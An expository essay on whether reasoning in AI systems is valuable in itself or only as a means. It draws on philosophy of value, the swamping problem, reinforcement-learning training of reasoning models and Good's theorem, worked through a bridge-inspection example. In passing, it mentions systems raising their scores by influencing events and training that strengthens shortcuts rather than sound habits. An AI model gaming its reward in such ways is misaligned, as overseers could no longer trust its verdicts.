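# Intrinsic and instrumental value of reasoning in AI systems

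## Three things reasoning can be valued for

Reasoning is the series of steps by which a person or a machine moves from a question to a conclusion. Many AI systems now write out such steps before they answer. Philosophers have long asked whether thinking is good only for what it leads to or also good in itself. People who build and buy AI systems face a version of this question when they decide which reasoning to reward in training, how to test it and how much of it to pay for, because those decisions depend on what they want the reasoning for.

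Suppose a city asks an AI system to judge whether its old road bridge has a crack. The system takes no new measurements and uses only the strain and vibration data that sensors on the girders have recorded over the years. It compares readings from cold nights with readings from hot afternoons, rules out a loose sensor and reports a crack in one girder, and the city closes the bridge.

A city official might value reasoning about a bridge's safety because it leads the city to close a dangerous bridge or keep a sound one open. This is the practical answer to why reasoning is valuable. An engineer might give the epistemic answer, that the reasoning was good because it led to a true verdict, and would have been just as good if nobody had been thinking of closing the bridge. According to the intrinsic answer, thinking a problem through well is good in itself, whatever the verdict and whatever the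 city does with it.

The three answers agree when everything goes well, so the differences between them are easy to miss. Suppose the city had already signed a contract to demolish the bridge. The verdict is still true, but it changes nothing. Or suppose the girder is sound, but the crew that comes to close the road notices that the river has undermined a pier. The system's verdict is false, but it has a good effect. Finally, suppose a technician swapped two sensor labels years ago, and the system reasons faultlessly from the mislabelled records to a false verdict that shuts a safe bridge. Judged by how things turned out, this case has value only for someone who values careful thinking for itself.

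### Intrinsic, instrumental and epistemic value

A thing has instrumental value if it brings about something else that is valuable, and intrinsic value if it is valuable for its own sake. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Value*, which calls intrinsic value "final" value, gives a pile of cash in a mattress as an example of a purely instrumental good, since money is only good for what it can buy. Health has both kinds of value, because people need it to do other things but also care about it for itself. Someone who values reasoning for its own sake can likewise accept that it is also useful, for example in designing safe bridges.

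One way to find out what someone values intrinsically is to keep asking why. *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses the example of helping people in need. Helping is good because it meets their needs, and meeting their needs is good, perhaps, because it pleases them. The questions must eventually stop at something that "just is" good, and the goodness of everything earlier in the chain comes from it. The city wants an analysis of the records to learn whether the bridge has a crack, so that it can close the bridge in time to prevent deaths. Most people would stop asking why there. Someone who gives the intrinsic answer thinks the analysis also has some worth apart from what it leads to.

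Epistemic value is measured by truth, accuracy, knowledge or understanding, regardless of practical use. Practical benefits often follow. For example, as the encyclopedia's entry on epistemic value points out, true beliefs about local geography get people to work on time. The epistemic answer falls between the other two. Like the practical answer, it treats reasoning as a means, but the end is a good conclusion, whatever its effects on roads and traffic.

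Philosophers have a developed version of this position. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Consequentialism* describes a family of theories on which rules for forming beliefs are good because they promote something of epistemic value. Many defenders of these theories accept veritism, the view that only true belief has epistemic value for its own sake and only false belief has disvalue. A veritist would tell the city to respect its sensor data because people who respect their evidence tend to form accurate beliefs.

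But truth alone is a poor goal. "The bridge has a crack or it does not" is certainly true but useless to a city. The philosopher Isaac Levi, whose 1967 theory the encyclopedia describes, therefore gave the disinterested researcher two goals, truth and "relief from agnosticism", which means valuing an informative answer over a vague one. These goals conflict, and Levi allowed more than one way of balancing them.

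In Levi's theory, the value of accepting a conclusion excludes anything the acceptance later causes, even if that is more knowledge. Suppose the records favour the verdict "sound", but a report of a crack would release money for better sensors on every bridge in the city. The false report would leave the city with more true beliefs, but Levi's rule still favours "sound". Some philosophers object that a theory that ignores such consequences hardly counts as consequentialism, and the encyclopedia calls it "restricted". The restriction helps anyone who scores a machine's verdicts, because the score then depends on the question the city asked and the system cannot raise it through the effects of its answer.

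A buyer can adopt the epistemic answer without a theory of ultimate value. The city presumably cares about truth here because it cares about lives, but it may still use the system only for true verdicts and leave the decision about the road to its engineers.

### How training produces reasoning

A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a unit of text, often part of a word, and companies count and price model output in tokens. *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* (2025) gives the standard description, in which the model generates each token based on the prompt and all the tokens so far, and stops when it produces a special token that marks the end.

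A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought, before it answers. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, illustrate the difference with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without reasoning answered "sugar cube" and defended the answer line by line. A reasoning model went through the clues, considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and preferred the coffee beans. Not all of its chain of thought was sensible. For example, it wrote that the pencil and the candle seemed to fit well because being up high or being drowned was not key to how they are made. It still reached the right answer, so a correct answer does not show that every step was sound.

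This kind of reasoning takes extra computing power, in training and every time someone uses the model. Bengio and colleagues credit it with large gains in mathematics and other fields where a checker can verify the steps, but also report that some chains of thought are irrelevant, unproductive or repetitive.

An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking steps in an environment, such as searching, running code or sending messages. *Agent models* (2025) describes a design in which a model alternates between stretches of reasoning and actions that each use a tool on the outside environment. The system in the bridge case is an agent. It acts when it opens a file of vibration records or runs a statistical test, and it reasons when it works out which test would distinguish a crack from a loose sensor.

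Developers train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning. After each attempt, the model receives a numerical reward, and training makes whatever came before a high reward more likely. The reward can come from people's preferences between answers or from an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code runs correctly.

The Chinese company DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, published an unusually full account of the procedure. Its researchers gave a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero problems in mathematics, coding and logic, and the model made sixteen attempts at each. A program compared each final answer with the correct one, or ran the model's code against test cases. Nobody graded the steps, though the model did earn a separate reward for marking off its reasoning from its answer. Training then compared each attempt with the rest of its group:

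$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$, and $A_i$ is its advantage, which determines how strongly training pushes the model towards or away from that attempt. Suppose four of the sixteen attempts are correct and get a reward of 1, while the others get 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. (If every attempt has the required layout, the layout reward cancels out.) Training then makes the tokens of the correct attempts more probable and those of the wrong attempts less probable, but limits the size of each change.

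The adjustment applies to the whole attempt. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy complained that if a model tries several wrong approaches and still reaches the right answer, training strengthens the wrong approaches too. He called this "sucking supervision through a straw", because the model does a long piece of work and has only one number at the end to learn from.

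This crude method raised DeepSeek-R1-Zero's average score on a 2024 American mathematics competition from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. The model's responses also grew much longer, and it began to check its work and try alternative approaches, although the reward did not depend on length or checking. Longer reasoning became more common because it tended to come before right answers.

Hanna and Corrado (2025) proved this observation formally in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*. They define thinking as steps that earn no reward and change nothing in the outside world, but lead the system to act in a way that earns more reward later. In their model, each step of delay shrinks a future reward by a fixed factor. If the factor is 0.9, an action taken after three steps of thought earns 0.9³, or about 73%, of what it would have earned immediately. A system with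 the best possible policy, or rule for choosing what to do in every situation, therefore never thinks, because it already acts correctly and thinking would only delay the reward.

Training selects thinking anyway, because real systems start out far from the best policy. Hanna and Corrado show this with a corridor of ten positions and a reward at one end. Their simulated agent starts in an internal state in which it walks the wrong way, but one step of thought switches it to a state in which it walks towards the reward. After one round of improvement, the agent has learned to think first and then walk. After four rounds it skips the thought when it is close to the goal, and after ten it has stopped thinking. The value of thinking here is almost purely instrumental, because thinking only makes up for the agent not yet knowing what to do.

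The result depends on the assumptions that thinking earns no reward, that it takes as much time as acting, and that the world does not change while the agent thinks. Someone who values reasoning for its own sake would reject the first assumption. With the same discount factor of 0.9, a small reward for every step of thought, collected forever, adds up to ten times that reward. If one step of thought earns more than a tenth of what the goal is worth, the agent does best by standing in the corridor and thinking indefinitely.

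### Why builders and buyers cannot avoid the choice

Reinforcement learning needs a number, so a developer who trains a model this way has to pick something to reward. Under the practical answer the reward should depend on what happens to the bridge and the people on it. That is hard to arrange. Few bridges collapse, a closed bridge gives no sign of whether it would have fallen, and evidence may take years to arrive. The test has to compare the city's decision with the one it would have made without the analysis, and the bill should reflect the improvement. If the city was going to demolish the bridge anyway, even a brilliant analysis is worth nothing to it. (The same bridge, with figures, appears below in the estimate of what more thinking is worth.)

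The epistemic answer is easier to put into practice. Engineers can strip the paint from the girder and check for cracks, and the developer can reward verdicts that match what they find. The buyer then pays for accuracy, including accuracy about cracks that nobody was going to act on. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained this way, and mathematics suits the method because the correct answers are already known. But a buyer who wants safe bridges may settle for a good score on old records. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" in which performance in tests before release often seems to overstate how useful a system is in practice, because the tests leave out much of the complexity of real tasks.

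Someone who values reasoning for its own sake has to test and reward the steps themselves, and has to reward good thinking even when it leads to a false conclusion. That requires an account of what makes thinking good, and a reader or program that can recognise it. Paying by the token rewards only the quantity of thinking, so a repetitive chain of thought costs more than a short one that settles the question.

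Builders often mix their rewards. For the later model DeepSeek-R1, the researchers kept the reward for correct answers and added one for helpfulness, which they applied only to the final summary shown to the user, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning. They also rewarded the model for the share of its chain of thought in the intended language, because the earlier model had drifted between English and Chinese. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, this language reward made the model slightly worse at its tasks, but the researchers kept it because people prefer reasoning they can read. They rewarded a feature of the reasoning itself for the benefit of its readers, which is still different from valuing reasoning for its own sake.

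What people reward also differs from what the trained system ends up valuing, if it values anything. *Reward is not the optimization target* gives the example of a system rewarded for picking up trash. Training strengthens the routines that recognise trash, seek it out and put it away, and the author does not expect such a system to care chiefly about the reward signal. Similarly, a developer who rewards true verdicts about bridges strengthens whatever habits produced them, which might include respect for evidence or a shortcut that happens to work on this city's sensors.

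Anyone who commissions machine reasoning has to decide what it is for, including whether thinking has any value of its own, before estimating what more of it is worth. They then need ways to score conclusions, deal with systems that could raise their scores by influencing events, and check the reasoning steps before they can set a sensible budget or pay contributors fairly. The mathematics of 2026, in which machines supplied proofs that no person had understood, is a hard test for every part of this process.

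## Deciding whether thinking has value of its own

Someone who keeps asking why the city wants its analysis will usually stop at the lives it could save. Many philosophers hold that thinking well, and coming to know or understand something, are also good in themselves, even if no decision follows.

### Arguments that thinking is good in itself

One of the oldest arguments that thinking has value of its own is in Book 10 of Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*. Aristotle held that complete happiness is contemplation, the activity of the understanding, which he considered the best part of a person. He argued that people can contemplate more continuously than they can do anything else. They can also do it alone, whereas a just person needs other people to treat justly. Above all, contemplation seems to be the only activity that people love for its own sake, because "nothing arises from it apart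 from the contemplating". By contrast, people wage war for the sake of peace, and they engage in politics to gain power, reputation or the happiness of citizens.

Aristotle's contemplation differs somewhat from reasoning. He expected people who have attained knowledge to spend their time more pleasantly than people who are still seeking it. An engineer working out whether a sensor is loose is still seeking knowledge, so Aristotle's praise applies better to one who already understands how a girder carries its load and enjoys thinking about it. The argument therefore supports the value of understanding more directly than the value of the reasoning that leads to it.

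McGinn argues in *Thinking as the Good* that features such as clarity, precision, creativity, truth and explanatory power make thoughts good, whether or not those thoughts help anyone get what they want. His argument combines Descartes with Aristotle. What is good for a being depends on its nature, and a human self is essentially a thinking thing. People also digest, but digesting well is not part of their nature as conscious selves. He concludes that the highest human good must be thinking well.

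McGinn tests whether thinking has value of its own by imagining a utopia in which everyone can have any pleasure at the snap of a finger and nobody needs help. Its inhabitants have become muddle-headed, easily duped and incapable of a creative idea. Better thinking would not get them anything they want, yet McGinn judges that their lives lack something important. If he is right, thinking has value beyond its uses. But readers who share his judgment live in a world where muddled people get hurt, and their disapproval may be a habit learned there.

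A reader who signed as Joseph K. raised a different objection in a comment under the essay. Durability and a comfortable handle make a hammer better, but only for hammering. Clarity and precision might likewise make thinking better for some purpose, such as understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on intrinsic value describes a related point by the philosopher Peter Geach about the word "good". A yellow bird is a bird and is yellow, but a good singer is not a singer who is also good. Geach concluded that things are only ever good as members of some kind. If so, a chain of thought can be good reasoning without its existence being good. Michael Zimmerman replies that intrinsic value is a particular kind of moral value, so its defenders do not need anything to be "just plain good". Even so, listing what makes thinking excellent does not show that it has this moral value.

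Other philosophers find the value in the results of thinking, such as true belief and knowledge. The journal article *Why can't what is true be valuable?* quotes several of them. Alvin Goldman observed that people often want truth for its own sake, and thought that intellectual norms should treat true belief as valuable apart from its practical benefits. William Alston held that knowledge and understanding have intrinsic value. Bernard Williams applied the idea to people's dispositions to learn and tell the truth, and argued that no society could get by if it valued these dispositions only as means. Part of his case is therefore practical, since a society seems to need members who care about truth for more than its usefulness.

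The philosopher of education R. S. Peters tried to show that everyone is already committed to valuing truth. *Intrinsic value and educational value* (Gatley, 2021) explains his argument that nobody can seriously ask "why do this rather than that?" without wanting to know the facts that bear on the answer. That seems correct, but it doesn't show that people value truth for its own sake, as Peters hoped it would. City officials deciding whether to close a bridge want to know whether its girders are sound, but they may want to know only so that they can make the decision.

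### Where value comes from and how people value things

In *Two distinctions in goodness* (1983), Korsgaard argues that treating "intrinsic" and "instrumental" as opposites, as people often do, conflates two distinctions. The first is whether a thing has its value in itself (intrinsic) or gets it from some other source (extrinsic). The second is whether people value the thing as an end, for its own sake, or as a means. People can therefore value something as an end even if its value is extrinsic. Korsgaard's example is a gorgeously enamelled frying pan, which people may value for its own sake, though only because of the part it plays in their lives.

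Langton (2007), in *Objective and Unconditioned Value*, accepts the division but thinks it is incomplete. A man may value his wedding ring for the sake of his marriage, rather than for itself or as a tool. Penicillin had instrumental value for thousands of years before anybody knew about it, so being useful is a way of having value as well as a way of being valued.

Philosophers have mostly cared about whether a thing is worth having for its own sake, and the Stanford Encyclopedia uses the traditional word "intrinsic" for such value, wherever it comes from. Korsgaard points out that this value can depend on something outside the thing itself. A student who discovers a proof, for example, may have done something worthwhile for its own sake, while a classmate who copies out the same proof has not. If the value of reasoning depends on who did it and how, reading a machine's chain of thought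 cannot settle whether the machine's reasoning is valuable for its own sake.

### Arguments against

The simplest opposing view is that all value lies in satisfying desires, and that thought is a means of satisfying them. Thought would then have only instrumental value, and McGinn's utopians would lack nothing. This view can still account for curiosity, because some people want to understand things for no further purpose. But the value of that understanding then depends on someone wanting it. An analysis that nobody wants, and that serves no other desire, would be worthless however good it was.

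John Dewey, the American pragmatist, rejected the fixed division between means and ends. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, pragmatists such as Dewey hold that the world keeps changing, that the solution to one problem causes the next, and that an end in one context is a means in another. They conclude that a timeless list of things to pursue for their own sake is a mistake. For example, the verdict on the girder is the end of the analysis and a means to closing the bridge, and the closure creates a traffic problem that needs its own analysis. Monroe Beardsley went further and argued that all value is extrinsic, partly because nobody could know that a thing had intrinsic value. The encyclopedia replies that this would not show that nothing has intrinsic value, and that a thing can be valuable both as a means and for itself, but this reply does not refute Dewey's objection to fixed lists.

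A third difficulty concerns trivial truths. If true belief is good for its own sake, it should be good to know even how many grains of sand are on a beach, an example from Ernest Sosa. Goldman responded by counting only truths on topics of interest. Zagzebski, in *The Search for the Source of Epistemic Good* (2003), replies that being curious about the number of grains doesn't make knowing it any better. Paul Horwich suggests that every truth has some value, but that finding out the trivial ones often takes more effort than they are worth. Wrenn, in *Truth is not (very) Intrinsically Valuable*, argues that every other intrinsic good is better than truth, and that the best explanation is that truth is not an intrinsic good.

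Machines make Horwich's defence harder to rely on. Nobody spends a life counting sand, because the effort would obviously be wasted. But a program can compare every pair of readings the sensors ever took and state millions of true conclusions with very little computation. If each conclusion had even a small fixed value and these values added up, enough of them would be worth more than the bridge. Anyone who values true conclusions for their own sake therefore has to say which ones have this value, or deny that it adds up.

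### The swamping problem

Even if true belief is good, at least about things that matter, it is unclear what good reasoning adds to it. Plato raised this problem in the *Meno*, where a traveller who merely has a true belief about the road to Larissa gets there just as well as one who knows the way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Value of Knowledge* starts from the *Meno*.

Zagzebski's version is about coffee. A reliable espresso machine is good because espresso is good. Once a good cup is on the table, however, it makes no difference whether it came from a reliable machine or from a bad one that happened to work that morning. If beliefs are like coffee, a true belief is no better for coming from good reasoning. Philosophers call this the swamping problem, because the value of the truth swamps the value of the reliable process. Olsson (2009), in *In Defense of the Conditional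 Probability Solution to the Swamping Problem*, sets out the argument in three steps:

1. Knowledge is true belief that a reliable process has produced.
2. If a belief is already true, its reliable origin does not make it more valuable.
3. So knowledge is no more valuable than a true belief with an unreliable origin.

The support for step 2 is the veritist idea that only true belief matters in the end.

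Suppose two systems examine the city's records and both correctly identify a bridge's cracked girder. One compared records from cold nights with those from hot afternoons. The other has a fault that makes it report a crack in every bridge with green paint. The swamping argument implies that, for this bridge, the second system's verdict is just as good as the first's.

J. Adam Carter and Benjamin Jarvis think this argument proves too much. If reliability adds no value to a true belief, then by the same logic it adds none to a false one. Given some other plausible premises, it follows that being justified never makes a belief any better as a belief. In the case of the swapped sensor labels, the system's faultless reasoning would add no value to its verdict. Carter and Jarvis take this as a reason to doubt step 2, though other philosophers dispute their reasoning.

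The argument also assumes that the belief is true, since the swamping problem is about whether any value is left over once the truth is known. The city can almost never assume this. Until someone strips the paint from the girder, the quality of the reasoning is much of the evidence that the verdict is true, so the city has good reason to care about it.

Plato thought knowledge was worth more than true belief because it is more stable. A traveller who knows the route to Larissa keeps going when the road seems to bend the wrong way, while one with a lucky belief may turn back. Similarly, engineers who understand why the cold nights matter will not reopen the bridge after a week of normal readings in warm weather. The advantage in both cases is practical, so it does not show that thinking has value of its own.

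### Reliable reasoning and future truths

Goldman and Olsson have a more general reply, which Olsson defends in his paper. They accept that the origin of a true belief adds no value to the belief itself. But they argue that a person who reached it by a reliable method is more likely to form true beliefs of the same kind later, so it is better to be in that person's position.

Suppose the careful system is right about 90% of bridges and the green-paint system about 50%. Both were right about the first bridge, but of the next forty, the careful system should get about 36 right and the green-paint system about 20. Now suppose the city has one of these systems and thinks it equally likely to be either. Before any verdict comes in, the city should expect 70% accuracy. After one verdict turns out to be true, the chance that it has the careful system rises to about 64%, and the expected accuracy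 on the next bridge rises to about 76%. If the city then learns that good reasoning produced the verdict, the expected accuracy rises to 90%, so the quality of the reasoning is worth knowing even when the city already knows the verdict is true.

Olsson's reply depends on four conditions: similar problems must recur, the method must remain available, the person must tend to use it again, and it must stay reliable. He says these conditions normally hold, but not always. They can easily fail with AI systems. The company may replace the model before the city examines its next bridge, or a method that works on steel girders may fail on concrete ones. If the city will ask a question only once, good reasoning has no extra value on Olsson's account.

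Jonathan Kvanvig objects that someone who only wants chocolate gains nothing by swapping a list of shops that sell it for a list of shops that both sell it and are likely to sell it. Olsson answers that this example leaves out future benefits from the start, because it considers only today's purchase. Isaac Levi, whose theory also ignored later consequences, objects that inquirers do not now value the true beliefs they might form later. Olsson replies that on a journey to Larissa with three junctions, a traveller whose guide got the first junction right by luck would surely want to know that before following the guide to the second.

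Olsson is persuasive about the guide, but good reasoning about the first bridge is mainly a sign that the system will do well on others, so a city could get a lucky verdict today, buy the careful system tomorrow and be just as well off. The value that Goldman and Olsson identify is also still that of a means to more true beliefs. It gives buyers a reason to prefer reliable reasoning, but not to value it for its own sake. Goldberg's *A novel Process Reliabilist response to the Swamping Problem* appeals to the modal properties of reliably formed beliefs, which concern how things could have gone, instead of these probabilities.

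### Knowledge and understanding as achievements

Zagzebski instead concludes from the coffee example that knowing must be more like an act of the knower than like the product of a machine, since nothing about a machine can improve the espresso in the cup. People judge an act partly by its motive, and a rescue is better when the rescuer acts out of compassion. In the same way, she argues, a true belief is better when the believer reached it through intellectual virtues that rest on a love of truth, and the believer then deserves credit for the truth.

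Zagzebski distinguishes what is admirable from what is desirable, and holds that a false belief can still be admirable. On her view, an engineer who reasoned carefully from the records with the swapped sensor labels would deserve admiration for that reasoning, though nobody would want the false conclusion. Of the replies to the swamping problem, hers most strongly supports the view that thinking has value of its own.

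Other philosophers think she was too quick to deny that the coffee could gain value from its source. Berit Brogaard argues that a valuable cause can sometimes make its effect more valuable. The standard example is a dress that belonged to Princess Diana, which people value for its own sake and more than an exact replica. The dress's extra value, like that of Korsgaard's frying pan, depends on its relation to something else. A true belief might likewise gain value from its origin.

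Sosa and John Greco develop the idea of credit without requiring love of truth. They begin with performances that have an aim, such as shooting an arrow at a target. A shot is an achievement only if it hits the target because it is skilful. If one gust of wind blows a skilful shot off course and another blows it back, the hit is not an achievement. On this account, achievements are valuable for their own sake, and knowledge is an intellectual achievement. The green-paint verdict does not qualify because it is true by luck. Defenders can say that trivial or wicked achievements have little or no value overall.

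Knowing something does not always involve much achievement, however. In Jennifer Lackey's example, a visitor to Chicago asks the first adult she meets for directions and gets the right answer. She now seems to know the way, but most of the credit belongs to the passer-by. Similarly, a city official who reads "crack in the north girder" in a machine's report may know about the crack without having achieved much.

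Some philosophers therefore think that understanding is the more valuable state. Kvanvig says it requires a person to grasp how their beliefs on a subject fit together. Greco (2021), in *The value of knowledge*, reports Duncan Pritchard's view that understanding is especially valuable because only understanding is a genuine intellectual achievement. Carter and Gordon, in *On Pritchard, Objectual Understanding and the Value Problem*, say he means understanding why something is so. The official who works out why the cold nights matter has achieved something that the official who reads only the verdict has not. Some mathematicians draw a similar distinction between following a proof and learning only that a theorem is true.

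Philosophers disagree about whether understanding is more valuable than knowledge. Brogaard points out that Kvanvig compares understanding a whole subject with knowing a single fact. Knowing a whole subject also requires beliefs that fit together, so a fair comparison may leave no difference in value. Catherine Elgin argues that people can understand through falsehoods, as physicists do when they use the ideal gas law, which no actual gas obeys. If she is right, someone who values understanding for its own sake will sometimes prefer a simplified explanation to a strictly accurate one.

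### What a machine would need

Goldman and Olsson's account is the easiest to extend to machines, because an AI system can be worth consulting again without being conscious. The value they describe depends on a reliable method and on problems that recur, and Olsson says that a creature need not appreciate this value or even be able to.

A machine's answer is an achievement in Sosa and Greco's sense only if the machine has an aim of its own and a skill that explains its success. Many systems clearly succeed through something like skill, but it is less clear whether they have aims of their own, and some of the credit may belong to the engineers who built them. Zagzebski also points out that crediting an espresso machine for the coffee doesn't make the coffee taste better. On her view, a true sentence on a screen is likewise only a product. To know something in her sense, a machine would have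 to believe it because it valued the truth.

That condition is demanding because Zagzebski takes a motive to be an emotion that starts and directs action. Training can reward a model for correct answers without making it care about truth.

McGinn's argument concerns human beings and creatures relevantly like them, and his claim about their highest good rests on what a conscious self essentially is. A chain of thought can be clear and creative, but on this argument those features are not enough to give it intrinsic value. Aristotle likewise treats contemplation as part of a happy life, with a pleasure of its own. A computer's ability to reason for longer than any philosopher without tiring is therefore irrelevant here unless its existence can go well or badly for it.

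Philosophers disagree about whether language models meet even the weaker of these conditions. Cappelen and Dever's *Going Whole Hog* (2025) argues that sophisticated models have understanding, beliefs, desires, knowledge and intentions. Krzanowski and Lipińska's *The Epistemological AI Turn* (2026) holds that such models lack belief and justification and cannot evaluate truth, so they do not have knowledge as justified true belief. Zharov's *Turing Test as an Epistemological Trap* (2026) criticises the Turing test from virtue epistemology, Zagzebski's tradition, and concludes that imitating knowledge is not the same as having it. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* examines models' internal representations and their dispositions to act. For *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar, Stamatiou and colleagues (2024) surveyed 100 professional philosophers and computer scientists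 about how to define knowledge and whether language models can be said to know things.

These works are about whether models know, believe or intend anything. Whether a machine's knowledge would be worth having for its own sake is a separate question, and the older texts on value help little with it. Olsson wrote about creatures that have to find their way around, and Zagzebski used machines to show what knowers are not like. Even if Cappelen and Dever are right that models have beliefs and desires, someone would still have to argue that a model can love truth, or that understanding is good for it.

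For now, the strongest candidate for intrinsic value in the bridge case is the understanding that the city's engineers gain if they can follow the analysis. The machine's reasoning would then be a means to something that may be good in itself, which is a reason to ask for an explanation as well as a verdict. But Gatley points out that an activity's intrinsic value does not determine how much time a school should give it. Looking at original paintings may be worthwhile for its own sake, but few people would give it a large share of the school week, and learning to read belongs in that week even if reading is only a means. Similarly, a city that values understanding for its own sake still has to decide whether to spend an hour on it or on inspecting the next bridge.

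## Estimating what more thinking is worth to a decision

A city that can pay for either another hour of analysis or an inspection of its next bridge needs to estimate what the hour is worth. If the city wants reasoning for its practical effects, it can use decision theory to estimate how much the reasoning would improve the decision on average, then subtract its cost.

Suppose the city's engineers put the chance of a crack at 0.1. Closing the bridge costs $2 million. Leaving it open costs $30 million if there is a crack and nothing if there isn't. Without further analysis, the expected cost of leaving the bridge open is 0.1 × $30 million = $3 million, so the city should close it and pay $2 million.

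The AI system's analysis is right 90% of the time, whether or not there is a crack. It will report a crack with probability 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, and half of those reports will be false alarms.

| Report | Chance of this report | Chance of a crack afterwards | Best decision | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Cracked" | 0.18 | 0.5 | Close | 20 |
| "Sound" | 0.82 | 0.012 | Stay open | 3.7 |

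The expected cost is now 0.18 × 20 + 0.82 × 3.66 = 6.6, down from 20, so the analysis is worth 13.4, or $1.34 million. All of that value comes from the "sound" reports, because after a "cracked" report the city does what it would have done without the analysis.

The answer depends heavily on the system's accuracy. An analysis that is right 80% of the time is worth only 8.8, and one that is right less than about 61% of the time is worth nothing, since the city would close the bridge whatever the analysis found. A perfect analysis would let the city pay 20 only when there was a crack, for an average cost of 2, so no analysis of this bridge, however long, can be worth more than 18.

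### Good's theorem

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that looking at free evidence before choosing never lowers expected utility, and raises it if there is any chance that the evidence will change which choice is best. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is. For the city, it is the cost with a minus sign. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, points out that Janina Hosiasson had published the result in 1931.

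The proof compares two orders of doing things. Let $P(h,e)$ be the chance that the bridge is in state $h$ and the report is $e$, and let $u(a,h)$ be the utility of action $a$ in that state. Then

$$\sum_e \max_a \sum_h P(h,e)\,u(a,h)\;\ge\;\max_a \sum_e \sum_h P(h,e)\,u(a,h)$$

On the left, the city picks the best action for each report and adds up the results. On the right, it picks one action for all reports. The left side cannot be smaller, because a city that can respond to the report can still choose the same action for every report. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare it to a government that can set a different tax regime in each state and so does at least as well as it would with one national regime.

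This result holds only on average. There is a 1% chance that the bridge has a crack and the system reports "sound", in which case relying on the analysis costs 300 instead of 20. Good's theorem guarantees only that, before the report comes in, the expected loss from being misled like this is smaller than the expected gain from being helped.

It also has conditions. Gathering the evidence must require no money or time and must not mean giving up other opportunities. It must also not alter the thing the evidence is about. Brian Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge* gives an example from an Abbott and Costello film, in which Costello has to keep a match dry and tests it by lighting it, which uses it up. Finally, the person must be certain that they will revise their beliefs by the rules of probability and then choose the best action.

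A less obvious condition is that the possible pieces of evidence must not overlap. Ahmed and Salow imagine a clock with a single hand, sixty possible positions and no markings. A glance narrows the hand down to its true position and the two on either side. If the hand points at 53, the glance leaves 52, 53 and 54, two of which are even. Wherever the hand points, a glance makes the wrong answer to "odd or even?" look more likely. Someone who can bet on either answer, at 60 cents for a bet that pays a dollar if it wins, will reliably buy the losing bet after looking and would do better not to look. The example relies on the disputed assumption that the viewer cannot tell exactly which positions the glance has ruled out, since a viewer who could would know where the hand was.

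The best-known exception concerns attitudes to risk. Buchak (2010), in *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering*, argues that looking for more evidence is sometimes irrational, because the possible gains do not make up for the risk of being misled. On Buchak's theory of choice, which Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019), in *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence*, set out, a person starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function $r$ of the chance of getting at least that much. For a city that reads the analysis and acts on it, the worst outcome is −300, the next is −20 and the best is 0, so the value is

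$$-300 + r(0.99)\times 280 + r(0.81)\times 20$$

If $r(x)=x$, this gives −6.6, the ordinary expected cost. A cautious city might have $r(x)=x^2$, which shrinks the weight of every improvement. The value is then about −12.4, still better than the certain −20 from closing the bridge. With $r(x)=x^4$ the value falls to −22.4, and the city should turn down the analysis even if it is free. It knows that it would leave the bridge open after a "sound" report, and it now prefers a certain closure to that gamble.

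The city could avoid this problem by reading the report and closing the bridge regardless, but then the report would not affect its decision. Campbell-Moore and Salow leave open whether to accept that people may avoid evidence or to reject this kind of caution as irrational. They argue that if such caution is rational, avoiding evidence can sometimes be reasonable even for someone who only wants accurate beliefs. The exception is narrow for most buyers, because only someone with an extreme attitude to risk would refuse an analysis that cuts expected costs by two thirds.

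### Why thinking is not new evidence

Good's theorem is about gathering evidence, and the system in the bridge case doesn't gather any. The city had the sensor readings on file before anyone asked about a crack, and the system only works out what they show.

An ideal reasoner would gain nothing from more thinking. In standard Bayesian theory, which represents beliefs as probabilities, a rational person is already certain of every logical and mathematical truth. Those truths include what a set of readings implies about a girder, given a theory of how girders respond to heat and load. An ideal reasoner with access to the files would therefore already have the probability that a flawless analysis would produce. Thinking would be an experiment with only one possible result, so it could not change the decision.

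Real people and machines are not like this, so the theory needs adjusting before it can assign any value to their thinking. Pettigrew develops a 1967 proposal by the philosopher Ian Hacking that lets a person treat logical impossibilities as open until they have ruled them out. In Pettigrew's example, a student named Jonas wants to know whether a formula with two variables is true in all four possible cases. There are sixteen combinations of results, and only one is logically possible, but Jonas doesn't know which. If he starts with equal confidence in each, he gives the formula a 1/16 chance of being true in every case. When he works out the first line of the truth table and finds the formula true there, he rules out half of the combinations and the chance rises to 1/8. The remaining lines raise it to 1/4, then 1/2, and finally 1, so Jonas becomes certain without gathering any new evidence.

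Once thinking can change probabilities in this way, Good's theorem applies to it too. Skyrms shows that the theorem holds wherever a change of belief comes from, provided that the person trusts the change in advance. If they suppose that thinking will leave them with probability $x$ for a claim, they should now give the claim probability $x$ on that supposition. Today's probability must therefore equal the average of the probabilities they might end up with. The bridge figures meet this condition, because 0.18 × 0.5 + 0.82 × 0.012 is about 0.1, the city's initial probability of a crack.

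Ulysses failed the test before he met the Sirens because he expected to stop believing that the rocks were dangerous and did not trust that future opinion. Reasoning that aims at a welcome conclusion also fails it. As Skyrms puts it, "If you know where you're going, you're already there." If the city knows that the system looks only for arguments that the bridge is sound, and will end up 95% confident of it whatever the readings show, the city learns nothing from the report.

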